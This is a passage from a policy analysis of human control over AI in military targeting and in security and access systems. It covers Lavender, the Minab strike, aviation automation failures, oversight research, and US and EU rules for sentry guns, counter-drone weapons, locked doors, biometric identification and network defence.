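The best-known claims about human checks in AI-assisted targeting concern Lavender, software the Israeli military used in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said the military knew Lavender was wrong about one time in ten.

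The Israeli military denied using AI to identify people as terrorists. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently, under the law of war and the military's own rules.

Kahn and colleagues say in a footnote that the reports of decisions within seconds were "likely incorrect". They cite a Washington Post article from December 2024 and think commanders' choices about how much certainty to require were a better explanation. But their brief judgment relies on another outlet's reporting and does not settle what happened in individual cases. Israel's use of Lavender in its targeting work is well established, but the length and quality of the typical human check remain uncertain.

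If the officers' account is accurate, the check could hardly have worked, because confirming that a target is a man would not catch the more likely error of marking the wrong man. If the *Washington Post*'s version is closer to the truth, slower review might not have helped much either, because analysts could have carefully applied a standard that accepted too many mistakes. A rule about human control would then also have to limit how much uncertainty a commander may accept.

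### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the US war with Iran, US missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. The building had once been part of a neighbouring military compound. Sources give different death tolls, partly because some count only children:

| Source | Deaths |
| --- | --- |
| NDTV, carrying a Bloomberg report from June | An estimated 120 children |
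| Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, citing a later Bloomberg report | 123 children |
| UN-backed fact-finding mission, cited by Hindustan Times | More than 150 people |
| Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* | 155 children and staff |
| Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* | 168 people, including over 100 children |

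AI's role in the strike is much less certain than the strike itself. The Pentagon has not published its investigation. According to Hindustan Times, officials told Bloomberg that outdated images, faulty intelligence and heavy reliance on AI all contributed. Some staff at US Central Command reportedly expected Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials also blamed cuts in civilian-protection staff and the rush to prepare an assault that hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours.

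Palantir, which makes Maven, said it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. None of these accounts claims that AI chose the school by itself. Amnesty International found that US forces failed to take feasible precautions, but raised AI only as something for investigators to examine.

PressTV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), citing CNN, gives a competing account in which senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets was out of date. PressTV is Iranian state media, so its version needs confirmation. If it is right, better warnings would not have been enough, because commanders ignored the ones they had. If Bloomberg's officials are right, staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that somebody had checked. That would be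 an error of omission, which the aircraft experiments could not measure.

Either way, people made the final decisions, so a rule that required only a human in the loop would probably not have prevented the strike, though requiring someone to look at a recent image of each building might have.

### When should the person yield?

Airlines have more experience than armies with dividing authority between people and machines, and two disasters show the cost of dividing it badly.

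On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo jet were on a collision course near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a device that detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilots whether to climb or descend. The two devices coordinate so that they give opposite instructions. The air traffic controller was working alone at two workstations, with part of his warning system down for maintenance. He noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, their TCAS told them to climb. The Russian crew obeyed the controller, the cargo crew obeyed their TCAS, and both aircraft descended. The collision killed all 71 people on board.

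German investigators found that the rules on whether pilots should follow the collision-avoidance system TCAS or the controller were incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules now clearly require pilots to follow TCAS over a controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. TCAS uses more up-to-date information than the controller has, does one well-tested job, and coordinates with the other aircraft. A pilot who overrides it breaks that coordination without knowing what the other crew will do.

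The Boeing 737 MAX crashes support the opposite rule for a different machine. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down if a single sensor indicated that it was too high. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor gave false readings, and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down. The two crashes killed 346 people.

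The pilots had formal authority over MCAS throughout, since they could cut the power to the motor it used. But Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual before the first crash, and it assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would recognise the fault and respond within seconds. US safety investigators found that Boeing hadn't tested this assumption with the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew on the same aircraft cut the power and landed safely, with help from an extra pilot in the cockpit. The Ethiopian crew also cut the power, but the plane was flying so fast that they couldn't correct its trim by hand.

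Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares readings from two sensors, no longer acts repeatedly, and has limited force so that pilots can always overcome it. Pilots can therefore keep control even if they are slow to understand the problem.

A simple calculation explains why neither the person nor the machine should always prevail. Suppose a machine is wrong in a fraction *p* of cases. A supervisor corrects a fraction *c* of those errors but wrongly overrules a fraction *f* of the correct outputs. The supervisor reduces the total number of errors only if

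*p* × *c* > (1 − *p*) × *f*.

A supervisor who reduces a poor machine's errors may increase those of a very good one. If a machine makes 200 mistakes in 1,000 decisions and the supervisor catches 80, the supervisor can wrongly overrule up to 79 of the 800 correct decisions and still reduce the total number of errors. If the machine makes only ten mistakes and the supervisor catches four, wrongly overruling five of the 990 correct decisions is enough to increase the total.

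Medicine may already offer an example. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had the model evidently failed to use much of what it could offer, although written cases are much tidier than real ones.

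The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad, though they rarely are. If one wrongful attack is as bad as 50 needless delays, a supervisor who prevents four wrongful attacks is worth having even if they cause 199 needless delays. The crew of a ship under missile attack face almost the opposite trade-off, because a single delay could sink the ship. This is a good reason to require human approval for an offensive strike but not for last-resort missile defence, even if the same software runs both.

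### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, made the best-known case against relying on human oversight in a 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policies and found that most assumed people could tell an algorithm's good advice from its bad advice, which the research suggests they usually can't.

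Green had tested this in a 2019 experiment with Yiling Chen. They asked people to assess criminal defendants before trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the score did not make participants' decisions more accurate, and under some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them. The participants were not judges, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about courts.

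He then argues that an ineffective safeguard can be worse than none. An agency that wants to use a flawed algorithm can make it seem acceptable by pointing to the official who reviews its output. If something goes wrong, the agency and the software's maker can blame that official, who may have had neither the time nor the information to catch the mistake. So oversight policies can help governments adopt systems they should have rejected.

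Some cases in this field fit his argument well. Israel answered the reports about Lavender by saying that analysts examined each target, and the Pentagon answers concerns about AI by saying that a human is always in the loop. Neither statement includes evidence of how often those people reject a target. The European Commission's draft guidelines would let some software avoid the EU's high-risk rules because a person checks its output.

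The usual reply is that oversight fails when organisations do it badly and works if people have enough time, information, training and authority. Some evidence supports this. The West Point cadets followed bad advice less often than the public did, the accuracy ratings helped the doctors, and the programmers improved after they saw their results. A weak check can also be better than nothing. Participants in the coding study missed most of the hidden defects, but all 71 would have remained without a human check.

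The reply is less convincing as a defence of existing policies, because few of those policies guarantee any of the four conditions. It also risks becoming impossible to refute if its supporters blame every failure on the overseers' lack of training. The doctors in Pakistan had relevant training, but the flawed answers still misled them.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, and he wants the public to be able to review both before the agency goes ahead. He does not propose removing people from decisions. Public review would be harder for weapons, because the test results are often secret, but reviewers inside government could still demand the evidence.

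### When human control helps

Human control is most likely to prevent errors when the person has information that the machine lacks, as Petrov did during the 1983 false alarm. A targeting officer with a fresh satellite image could catch an outdated record, but an officer who sees only the record has little basis for questioning it.

Adding more people does not prevent errors if they all share the same mistaken belief. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was close, as did his snipers and machine-gun team. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. He still wants people to make lethal decisions in ground combat, because he doubts that AI can judge intentions in such confusion. But he thinks software that pointed out contradictions might have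 changed the outcome. According to NDTV, some targeting experts similarly hope that automatic checks against public maps could flag suspicious targets for people to review.

The person also needs **enough time for each decision, and few enough decisions**. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that having people approve every action an AI agent takes is already becoming hard to sustain. Microsoft has argued that only uncertain or high-impact actions should go to a person. Microsoft sells such agents, so it has an interest in fewer interruptions, but the evidence on attention and effort supports its proposal. The danger is that the machine, or its maker, then decides what counts as uncertain.

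The point at which a person intervenes can matter as much as how much time they have. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its finished output, and need to supervise it while it works. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on AI when they had to make their own decision before seeing its recommendation. It also reports that explanations reduce over-reliance if they make the AI's answer easy to check, but can increase it if they don't.

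**Skill at the underlying task** seems to protect people better than familiarity with AI, at least in the coding study. But people who only supervise may lose that skill over time. Airlines make pilots practise emergencies in simulators partly for this reason, and a control rule could require similar practice.

The overseer needs real authority and a safe alternative. Formal authority did not save the 737 MAX crews, because the manual hadn't explained the software they faced and the controls became too hard to move. An officer who can reject a target only by explaining the delay to an impatient superior has a weaker form of the same problem. It helps if refusing has a tolerable result, such as an aircraft returning to base with its bombs.

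Finally, someone needs to measure whether the human supervisor catches mistakes. Airports already test security screeners by inserting false images of weapons into X-ray pictures and recording how many the screeners find. An organisation that uses AI could also plant known errors, under realistic workloads, and count both the errors its staff miss and the correct outputs they reject. From those two counts and the AI's own error rate, it could work out whether the supervisor reduces errors or adds to them.

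## Which rules already cover AI that runs security and access systems?

Different rules cover AI that guards buildings and networks, depending on whether it shoots, locks a door or blocks a login, and on who runs it. Identical gun turrets at a US army base, a nuclear weapons plant and a private warehouse would fall under three different sets of rules. Software that defends computer networks faces fewer requirements for human control than any of the turrets.

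### Guns on two borders

In 2010, South Korea began a trial of Samsung Techwin's SGR-A1 sentry gun in the Demilitarized Zone between the two Koreas. The gun detects people with cameras and heat sensors, and it can demand a password through a loudspeaker and check the reply with voice recognition. Some early press reports described a mode in which it fires without an order, but the manufacturer said that year that the gun could not shoot automatically at what it detected. South Korea said that, in practice, a soldier watching the video decided whether to fire.

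Israel's guns along the Gaza border are easier to classify because they have a human in the loop. Since about 2008, soldiers in control rooms have watched video from armoured turrets and fired the guns remotely, with a commander's approval. This also makes the guns depend on their link to the control room. On 7 October 2023, Hamas used small drones to drop explosives on observation towers and remote guns, disabling some of them and helping its fighters cross the fence.

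The Super aEgis II turret has an automatic mode that its customers reportedly weren't using as of 2017, but a customer could start using it just by changing its orders. Directive 3000.09 partly addresses this problem, because the Department of Defense doesn't give the semi-autonomous exemption to any weapon with a mode intended for autonomous use. A US base that bought a turret with a working automatic mode probably couldn't avoid the directive's review by telling its guards to leave that mode off. The exemption for defending installations wouldn't apply either, because these turrets target people.

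The directive does not bind South Korean or Israeli commanders. They must follow their own armies' orders and international law, which doesn't specify what the operator of a border gun has to do before it fires.

### Nuclear guards, police and a shotgun trap

The US Department of Energy, which owns the country's nuclear weapons laboratories and plants, has installed remotely operated guns at some of its sites. A guard in a protected room aims through a camera and fires. The guard is harder to kill there than at an exposed post, and can take over a second gun without crossing open ground.

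Directive 3000.09 applies only to the Department of Defense, so it doesn't cover these guns. Federal regulations for the Department of Energy's guards allow deadly force only in "extreme necessity", when lesser means have failed or cannot reasonably be used. They list the situations that may justify it, such as self-defence or preventing the theft of a nuclear weapon, and require a warning before shooting if feasible. At commercial reactors, section 73.55 requires owners to train armed staff to use deadly force when they reasonably believe it is necessary to defend themselves or others, or where other law allows it.

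These rules don't refer to autonomy, but they depend on a person judging whether force is necessary. If a gun fired by itself, a court would have no guard's belief to examine. The site's owner might argue that whoever switched on the gun had made the judgment beforehand, but that argument seems weak because the person could not have known who would approach or whether a warning would be enough.

The law for police and private guards is based on the same assumption. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that courts must judge police use of force from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene. Private guards mostly rely on ordinary state law on self-defence and defence of others.

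The closest precedent for an automatic gun is *Katko v. Briney* (1971), in which the Iowa Supreme Court considered a shotgun that a couple had rigged to fire when somebody opened a bedroom door in their empty farmhouse. It badly wounded a trespasser who was looking for old bottles and jars. The court upheld damages of $30,000 against the owners, because people may not use a device to inflict force that they couldn't lawfully use in person.

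That principle could apply to an AI-controlled turret without new legislation. A warehouse owner generally can't shoot a burglar merely to protect goods, so the owner couldn't let a turret do it either. The answer is less certain if the intruder is about to kill somebody, because a person at the scene might have been entitled to fire.

None of this bans armed machines. In 2016, police in Dallas killed a gunman with explosives attached to a remote-controlled robot. In 2022, San Francisco's board of supervisors voted to let police use robots for deadly force in extreme cases, then reversed its decision a week later after protests. A person made the decision to use force in Dallas, and a person would have made it in San Francisco. The larger weakness of use-of-force law is that it mostly takes effect after somebody has been hurt. It doesn't generally require a police department or guard company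 to test a machine's targeting or get its design approved, both of which the Pentagon must do.

### Drones over a base

Counter-drone defences fit the directive's exemptions much better than sentry guns do, because they attack machines. The treatment still varies with the device:

- A passive sensor that listens for a drone's radio signals is not a weapon, so the directive does not apply to it.
- A jammer that cuts a drone's radio link uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel. If it also complies with the separate policy on non-lethal weapons, it can skip senior review even when nobody supervises it.
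- An interceptor that picks out drones and rams them can skip the review only if an operator supervises it and it is defending a staffed base against "time-critical or saturation attacks".

The word "attacks" may not cover everything interceptors are used against. In December 2025 the Pentagon adopted a policy on drones over US territory, which the Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland* summarises. ("Department of War" is the Trump administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense, and "C-UAS" means measures against uncrewed aircraft.) The policy lets commanders act beyond a base's fence and counts unauthorised surveillance as a threat. The department deliberately avoided "overly prescriptive engagement criteria" to give commanders more discretion.

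Suppose a drone hovers near a fence for 20 minutes and films the runway. The commander could treat it as a threat under the 2025 policy and order an operator to bring it down. But the filming is hard to describe as a time-critical or saturation attack, so an interceptor intended to select and ram such drones on its own would seem to fall outside the directive's exemption and need senior review. The fact sheet doesn't mention autonomy, so a commander would have to work this out by reading the two policies together.

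Bases also need legal authority to bring down a drone, which federal law treats as an aircraft. Section 130i of title 10 of the US Code gives the Pentagon that authority for "covered" facilities and assets. Its application is confused. *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026), a report by the DoD Inspector General, identified more than 20 departmental documents on the domestic use of counter-drone systems, most of which are secret and some of which contradict one another. According to the Inspector General, an installation also keeps its right to defend itself against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A drone that only films might show neither, so a base that section 130i doesn't cover could find it harder to act against one.

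Few other organisations are allowed to stop a drone. Congress has given limited powers to do so to several federal agencies, including the departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Justice and Energy, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. In December 2025, Congress extended some of these powers to trained state and local police. The owner of a private power station may generally watch for drones but may not jam them or shoot them down, with or without a human in the loop.

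A mistake near El Paso, Texas, shows how a weapon can move from one set of rules to another. On 9 February 2026, border officers used a laser borrowed from the Pentagon on what they thought were drug cartels' drones. The targets were metallic party balloons, according to The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Defending the Homeland*. Nobody had coordinated the test with the Federal Aviation Administration, which temporarily closed the airspace within 11 miles of El Paso's airport. People reportedly chose to fire, so human approval of each shot didn't prevent the error. The directive has rules for how the Pentagon's own commanders use such weapons and for transfers abroad, but no equivalent rule for lending one to another US agency.

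The physical danger of targeting the wrong drone depends partly on how it is stopped. Jamming it might only interrupt somebody's filming, while hitting it with an interceptor could drop wreckage on a road. In the U.S. Army's *Media Roundtable with Brig. Gen. Matt Ross, Joint Interagency Task Force-401 Commander*, the head of the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it was concentrating on "low collateral" ways to defeat drones at home, because some battlefield methods are unsuitable there.

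### What the autumn memoranda speed up

On 28 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to get counter-drone systems into use faster. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, describes it as covering bases, critical infrastructure and other domestic assets. It shortens four kinds of approval:

- **Connection to military networks.** One department-wide process is supposed to cut the wait for tested systems from months to days or weeks.
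- **Radio frequencies.** The chief information officer has to review how units request the frequencies that counter-drone equipment needs, and recommend ways to speed up approval.
- **Weapons safety.** A military service may not repeat a review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
- **Legal review.** Lawyers should generally finish within ten days of receiving the information they need.

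The memorandum also makes refusing a request harder than approving one. According to ExecutiveGov, an official who rejects a request has to sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone work. The published summaries list no equivalent duty to explain an approval. If an official doesn't respond within 30 days, the requester must tell the secretary's office. Where tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, officials are to issue interim or conditional approvals while the longer-term paperwork continues.

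Some of this is justified. A base that waits six months for a radio frequency goes without that equipment's protection in the meantime, and two services gain little from checking an identical jammer twice. But an official who has doubts about how an interceptor selects targets must now justify a delay in writing, while approval needs no written justification. Ten days may be enough for lawyers to assess a jammer that closely resembles an earlier one, but it seems short for a weapon that uses a new AI model to tell a hostile drone from a police drone or a small aircraft.

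According to the department's release, published by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the memorandum does not change existing policies on operational use, including action under section 130i, or authorise anyone to break the law or compromise public safety. The release doesn't mention Directive 3000.09, whose design duties and senior review presumably still apply.

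The directive should also limit how far a service can reuse an old safety review. If a contractor retrains an interceptor's recognition software, the directive would still require testing, even if the service calls it the same configuration and argues that no material change has created a new risk. A substantial change might also need new senior approval.

Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance on 5 November. Vincent (2026) explains in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the changes mainly concern who handles the legal paperwork. Units now send completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. The corrected copy removes a deputy general counsel from that role and deletes a line that would have had the deputy help coordinate a "fielding review". Officials must record any delay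 or denial as a "risk of inaction". None of the reported corrections adds or removes a requirement for human control.

Federal agencies separately signed an agreement that month to counter unauthorised drones without compromising civilian safety (Vincent, 2026, *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*). After the balloons at El Paso, that kind of coordination is at least as important as faster approval.

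### Doors that have to open

Rules for locked doors are much older than AI. Most US states and cities base their requirements on model codes, chiefly the International Building Code and the National Fire Protection Association's *Life Safety Code*. Under these codes, people inside must generally be able to open an exit door without a key or special knowledge. Federal workplace safety rules require the same of most private employers and forbid any device on an exit door that could restrict the door's emergency use if the device fails.

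Suppose an office has glass doors with magnetic locks, and AI software locks down a floor because somebody's badge has appeared in two cities within an hour. In one common arrangement that the codes allow, several things would still release the doors from the inside:

1. A sensor detects a person walking towards the door and unlocks it.
2. If the sensor misses the person, a button beside the door cuts the power to the lock directly, without relying on the access software. The door then stays unlocked for at least 30 seconds.
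3. The fire alarm or sprinkler system unlocks the door when it activates.
4. A power failure also unlocks it, because a magnetic lock needs electricity to hold.

The software can stop people from entering the floor, but the codes in effect let anyone inside the building, including an intruder, override it to leave. They don't require anyone to monitor the software or approve its decisions.

A fail-secure lock can meet the same requirement if an ordinary handle on the inside releases it mechanically. Such a lock can keep thieves out while still letting workers escape.

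The codes permit some exceptions. Some doors may stay locked for 15 seconds after someone pushes on them, or 30 with official approval, as long as a fire alarm releases the lock immediately. Prisons and some hospital units can lock people in. Under the federal workplace rules, an employer may lock people in only at mental, penal or correctional facilities, and only if supervisory staff are continuously on duty and there is a plan to get people out in an emergency. The staffing condition is a requirement for human control, so a prison that replaced its staff with software would probably break the rules, even if the software opened the doors correctly in every drill.

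Exit rules do little for people who need to get in. They do not guarantee a nurse access to a drug storeroom if software wrongly suspends her badge. Coverage also depends on which edition of a code a city has adopted, and older buildings may follow older requirements. Memorandum M-25-21 generally requires US federal agencies to have suitable human oversight of AI that controls access to their buildings, but it does not apply to private hospitals and offices.

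### Two people to confirm a face

The EU's AI Act has a much stricter rule for remote biometric identification, in which AI identifies people by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database, typically from a distance and without their active involvement. Under Article 14(5), the organisation using the system may not act or make a decision based on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

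A private airport operator might use cameras to compare every face in a terminal with a list of banned passengers. The software could lock the gate in front of a matched passenger within a second, but Article 14(5) requires two people to confirm the match first. This puts two humans in the loop, whereas the rest of Article 14 generally accepts a person who can step in. Sending a guard to look more closely might also count as an action based on the match, although that is less clear.

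The two-person check may be quicker than it sounds. Recital 73 allows the two people to come from different organisations, and one can be the system's operator. Automatic log entries may be enough to record their separate checks. The law does not specify how separate the checks have to be. A second person who sees that a colleague has already clicked "confirm" may simply agree, and the two approvals would then provide little more protection than one.

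The two-person check will not apply until 2 December 2027, the revised date for the high-risk uses listed in the law. EU or national lawmakers may also waive it for police, migration, border control or asylum uses if they consider two checks disproportionate. In these settings, a false match could lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border. Since February 2025, the AI Act has generally banned police from using live remote identification in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding a missing person. Even then, police may not make a decision with an adverse legal effect based only on the system's output.

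**Biometric verification**, which only checks whether a person is who they claim to be, is regulated much more lightly. For example, an employee holds up a badge, and the door system compares her face with the one photograph stored under her name. The AI Act excludes systems used only for this purpose from its high-risk category for remote identification, so nobody has to confirm the match before the door opens. Recital 17 lists unlocking a device and security access to premises as examples, and states that these systems probably have only a minor impact on people's rights.

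The distinction makes sense for a door that hundreds of people use each morning, because requiring two people to approve every entry would make the system useless. A door without badges, where an employee looks into a camera and software searches the photographs of all 2,000 staff, is harder to classify. This is identification, because the software has to find out who she is. But she takes part knowingly and at close range, so it probably isn't *remote* identification.

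A system with only a minor impact on rights can still have serious consequences. A false rejection could keep a technician out of a control room during an emergency, and a false acceptance could admit a saboteur. EU data protection law restricts the use of biometric data and gives people some protection against significant decisions made entirely by machines, including a right to human intervention. Those protections might help an employee whom software had locked out of work for a month, but they would come too late for the technician in an emergency.

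### Network defence is outside two sets of rules

The AI Act makes another exception for software that protects computer systems. It treats AI used as a safety component in running critical infrastructure as high-risk, but Recital 55 states that components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not qualify. Recital 54 also excludes from the high-risk category biometric systems intended solely to support cybersecurity or personal data protection. A fingerprint check that guards a server login would therefore be exempt from the high-risk duties, including the stop procedure in Article 14.

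A water company could install AI that watches its network for intruders and disconnects any computer that seems compromised. If the software had no other purpose, the company could treat it as outside the high-risk category, even if it could disconnect the pump controller. If the same software also looked for mechanical faults and shut pumps down to protect them, it would no longer be used *solely* for cybersecurity. The exception depends on the software's purpose, even though the harm to customers could be the same in both cases.

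Suppliers might not be able to rely on the exception. A recital helps courts interpret a law but can't override its articles, and the AI Act's definition of a safety component includes any component whose failure endangers people or property. A regulator could argue that software able to stop a town's water meets that definition, whatever its supplier calls it. But the recital's wording is fairly plain, so the supplier would probably have the better argument.

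Directive 3000.09 similarly excludes cyberspace capabilities, whether they attack or defend. The EU's exception is narrower, because it covers only protective software, which can still count as high-risk on other grounds. The AI Act also doesn't cover systems that serve exclusively military purposes, so neither text's human control rules apply to software that defends only a military network.

Drafters made these exceptions because a directive on weapons is an odd place to regulate antivirus software, and a safety approval that took months could leave infrastructure open to new attacks. Other laws also cover cybersecurity. The EU's NIS2 directive requires the management of important companies to approve and oversee their cybersecurity measures, and managers can be liable for breaches. But it doesn't require anyone to be able to stop an individual disconnection.

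American health law has a more specific rule about access. The security rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act requires hospitals to have a procedure for obtaining necessary electronic patient records in an emergency. If AI blocks a doctor's account because she has logged in from an unusual ward, the hospital needs another way to reach the records. Microsoft recommends break-glass accounts for a similar purpose, but most of its customers have no legal duty to follow that advice.

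### Automatic response and human approval at the Pentagon

The Pentagon wants its networks to respond to attacks automatically, but it also requires a person to approve some of the changes AI makes to its software. The goal of automatic response comes from its zero-trust strategy, published in November 2022. Under **zero trust**, a network checks each request for access against the user's identity, the condition of the device and other signals, even if the user or device is already inside the network. The strategy set a deadline of the end of September 2027 for a basic level of protection across the department.

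Automation is one of the strategy's seven pillars. The plans call for software that carries out preset responses, such as blocking an account or isolating a device, and for machine learning and other AI to support more of those responses over time. Without automation, a network that checks millions of requests a day would need more analysts than it could hire.

The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) requires "human review and approval for AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functionality". The chief information officer approved the instruction on 31 August, and it took effect on 8 September. It applies to software across the department, including national security systems, but excludes early research and prototypes until they move into acquisition or operational use. Parts of the department can also request an exception.

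Suppose an officer's account starts copying thousands of files at three in the morning. Zero-trust software could immediately suspend the account and disconnect the officer's laptop, because people had approved that response in advance. An AI coding tool then traces the intrusion to a flaw in the login program and writes a fix. The fix changes a security-critical function, so a person has to approve it before the department uses it.

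The two policies are compatible in this case. The machine acts within existing rules, and a person approves changes to the program that applies them. Nuclear plants similarly let sensors raise the alarm but require a second operator to agree before anyone switches a sensor off. The Pentagon's instruction is broader in one way, since it requires approval for changes that strengthen protection as well as those that weaken it. That makes sense for code, because a faulty change intended as an improvement can lock out legitimate users or create a new vulnerability.

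The Department of War's instruction is harder to apply when the network is written as code. It describes "infrastructure-as-code", in which engineers manage networks and virtual machines through files they edit and store like other software. If AI responds to an intruder by rewriting the file that determines which networks connect, it is both defending the network and generating a change to it. Waiting for approval could give the intruder time to spread, but going ahead without approval would seem to breach the instruction if the change was security-critical. A practical solution would be for people to approve a limited set of emergency changes beforehand and let the AI choose among them.

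Besides requiring human approval, the instruction holds developers fully accountable for the security and functioning of code that AI writes for them (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). The department treats such code as "unverified input" and puts it through the same kinds of review and testing as code that people write. MeriTalk reports that approved AI services must also let designated authorities audit and monitor their use.

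The paragraph on approval doesn't require the reviewer to be someone other than the developer who asked for the change. This could be a serious weakness, given how many hidden defects the programmers missed in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. The instruction's other tests should catch some of what a tired reviewer misses. The instruction also requires the department to set performance benchmarks for each AI-enabled capability and monitor them continuously while it operates. This requirement comes closest to a duty to supervise the running system, but it would not require anyone to be watching when the software suspended the officer's account.

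### Coverage by system

The strictest duties in the table concern people who could be shot, trapped or misidentified. The rules have the largest gaps where software denies access to someone who needs it or disconnects equipment that others depend on.

| System | Main rule | Required human role | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Korean and Israeli border guns | International law and each army's orders | No fixed role in international law; stated practice is for a soldier to decide on each shot | New orders could permit automatic fire if the gun is capable of it |
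| Turret at a US base that selects people as targets | Directive 3000.09 | Design allows appropriate human judgment; three senior officials approve the weapon twice | Nobody has to approve each shot |
| Counter-drone weapons at US bases | Directive 3000.09 and section 130i | Supervisor for an autonomous interceptor to skip senior review; none for an exempt jammer | Unclear treatment of drones that only watch; no rule for loans to other US agencies |
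| Armed systems at US nuclear sites, and those of police and private guards | Use-of-force law | A person judges whether force is necessary | Mostly applies after a shooting; generally no advance approval of the machine's design |
| Exit doors in US buildings | Building codes and workplace safety rules | People inside can let themselves out; staff must be on duty where employers may lock exits | No general right to get in |
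| Remote biometric identification in the EU | AI Act, Article 14(5) | Two people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it | Starts in December 2027; possible exceptions for police and borders |
| Biometric verification at a door or login in the EU | Data protection law; outside the AI Act's high-risk category for remote identification | No approval of each match; some rights to human intervention after significant automated decisions | Little protection against an urgent false rejection |
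| Software used only to defend infrastructure networks in the EU | NIS2; Recital 55 keeps it out of the AI Act's safety-component category | Management approves and oversees the security measures | Nobody has to be able to stop an individual disconnection |
| Software that defends Pentagon networks | Zero-trust plans and the August 2026 instruction; outside Directive 3000.09 | A person approves AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functions | No approval needed for automatic responses within existing rules |

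## Should AI that runs security and access systems face comparable rules?

Hardly anyone appears to have proposed applying the rules for weapons directly to AI that runs doors, accounts and networks. Campaigners for meaningful human control concentrate on the use of force, while computer security specialists mostly discuss permissions, monitoring and testing. In May, CISA (2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA) and their counterparts in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published joint, non-binding guidance on AI agents. It recommends starting with lower-risk tasks, according to the law firm A&O Shearman.

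The case for binding rules rests on several separate arguments, and they support different kinds of rule.

### When a lockout endangers life

A security system can hurt people without being a weapon. Suppose an AI guards an ambulance service's network. A technician installs an update from a dispatcher's computer, and the computer starts contacting hundreds of other machines. This looks like an intruder spreading through the network, so the AI disconnects the computer, and ambulance crews stop receiving addresses.

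This is a good reason to regulate systems whose mistakes can endanger life, but it doesn't show that a person should approve each disconnection. If a real intruder were spreading ransomware, which makes files unusable until the victim pays, the service could lose its whole dispatch system while waiting for approval. A second dispatch desk on a separate network might protect patients better than an approver would. The argument also doesn't justify regulating software that can only disconnect office laptops.

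### One update, eight million computers

A mistake in widely used security software can affect thousands of sites within minutes, while a human guard's mistake usually affects one building.

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update to Falcon, security software from the US company CrowdStrike, crashed more than 8 million Windows computers, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Falcon watches computers for signs of attack and can block programs by itself. It includes AI, but CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a file of detection rules written by the company's engineers, which the company describes as "separate and distinct" from its AI.

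The rules in that file could refer to 21 pieces of information about a computer's activity, but the program that applied them received only 20. This did no harm for months because every earlier rule accepted any value in the 21st place. One of the new rules required a particular value there, so the program tried to read a 21st item, went past the end of its list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had passed the file because the checker was also designed for 21 items.

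Requiring a person to approve everything Falcon blocked would not have prevented the outage, because the computers crashed while Falcon was still applying the rule. A person approving the update might also have missed the fault, since the checker had found nothing wrong. CrowdStrike instead added tests and began releasing new files in stages, starting with a small group of computers and continuing only if nothing went wrong. It also gave customers more control over when and where they receive updates.

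Staged release would also limit the damage from an AI model that had learned to mistake a hospital's normal traffic for an attack. It might matter even more for AI, because a learned error may appear only in conditions that nobody thought to test. But customers who receive an update last are exposed to new attacks for longest. The outage is also a reason to control releases of all widely used security software, whether or not it contains AI.

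### Who answers for a locked gate?

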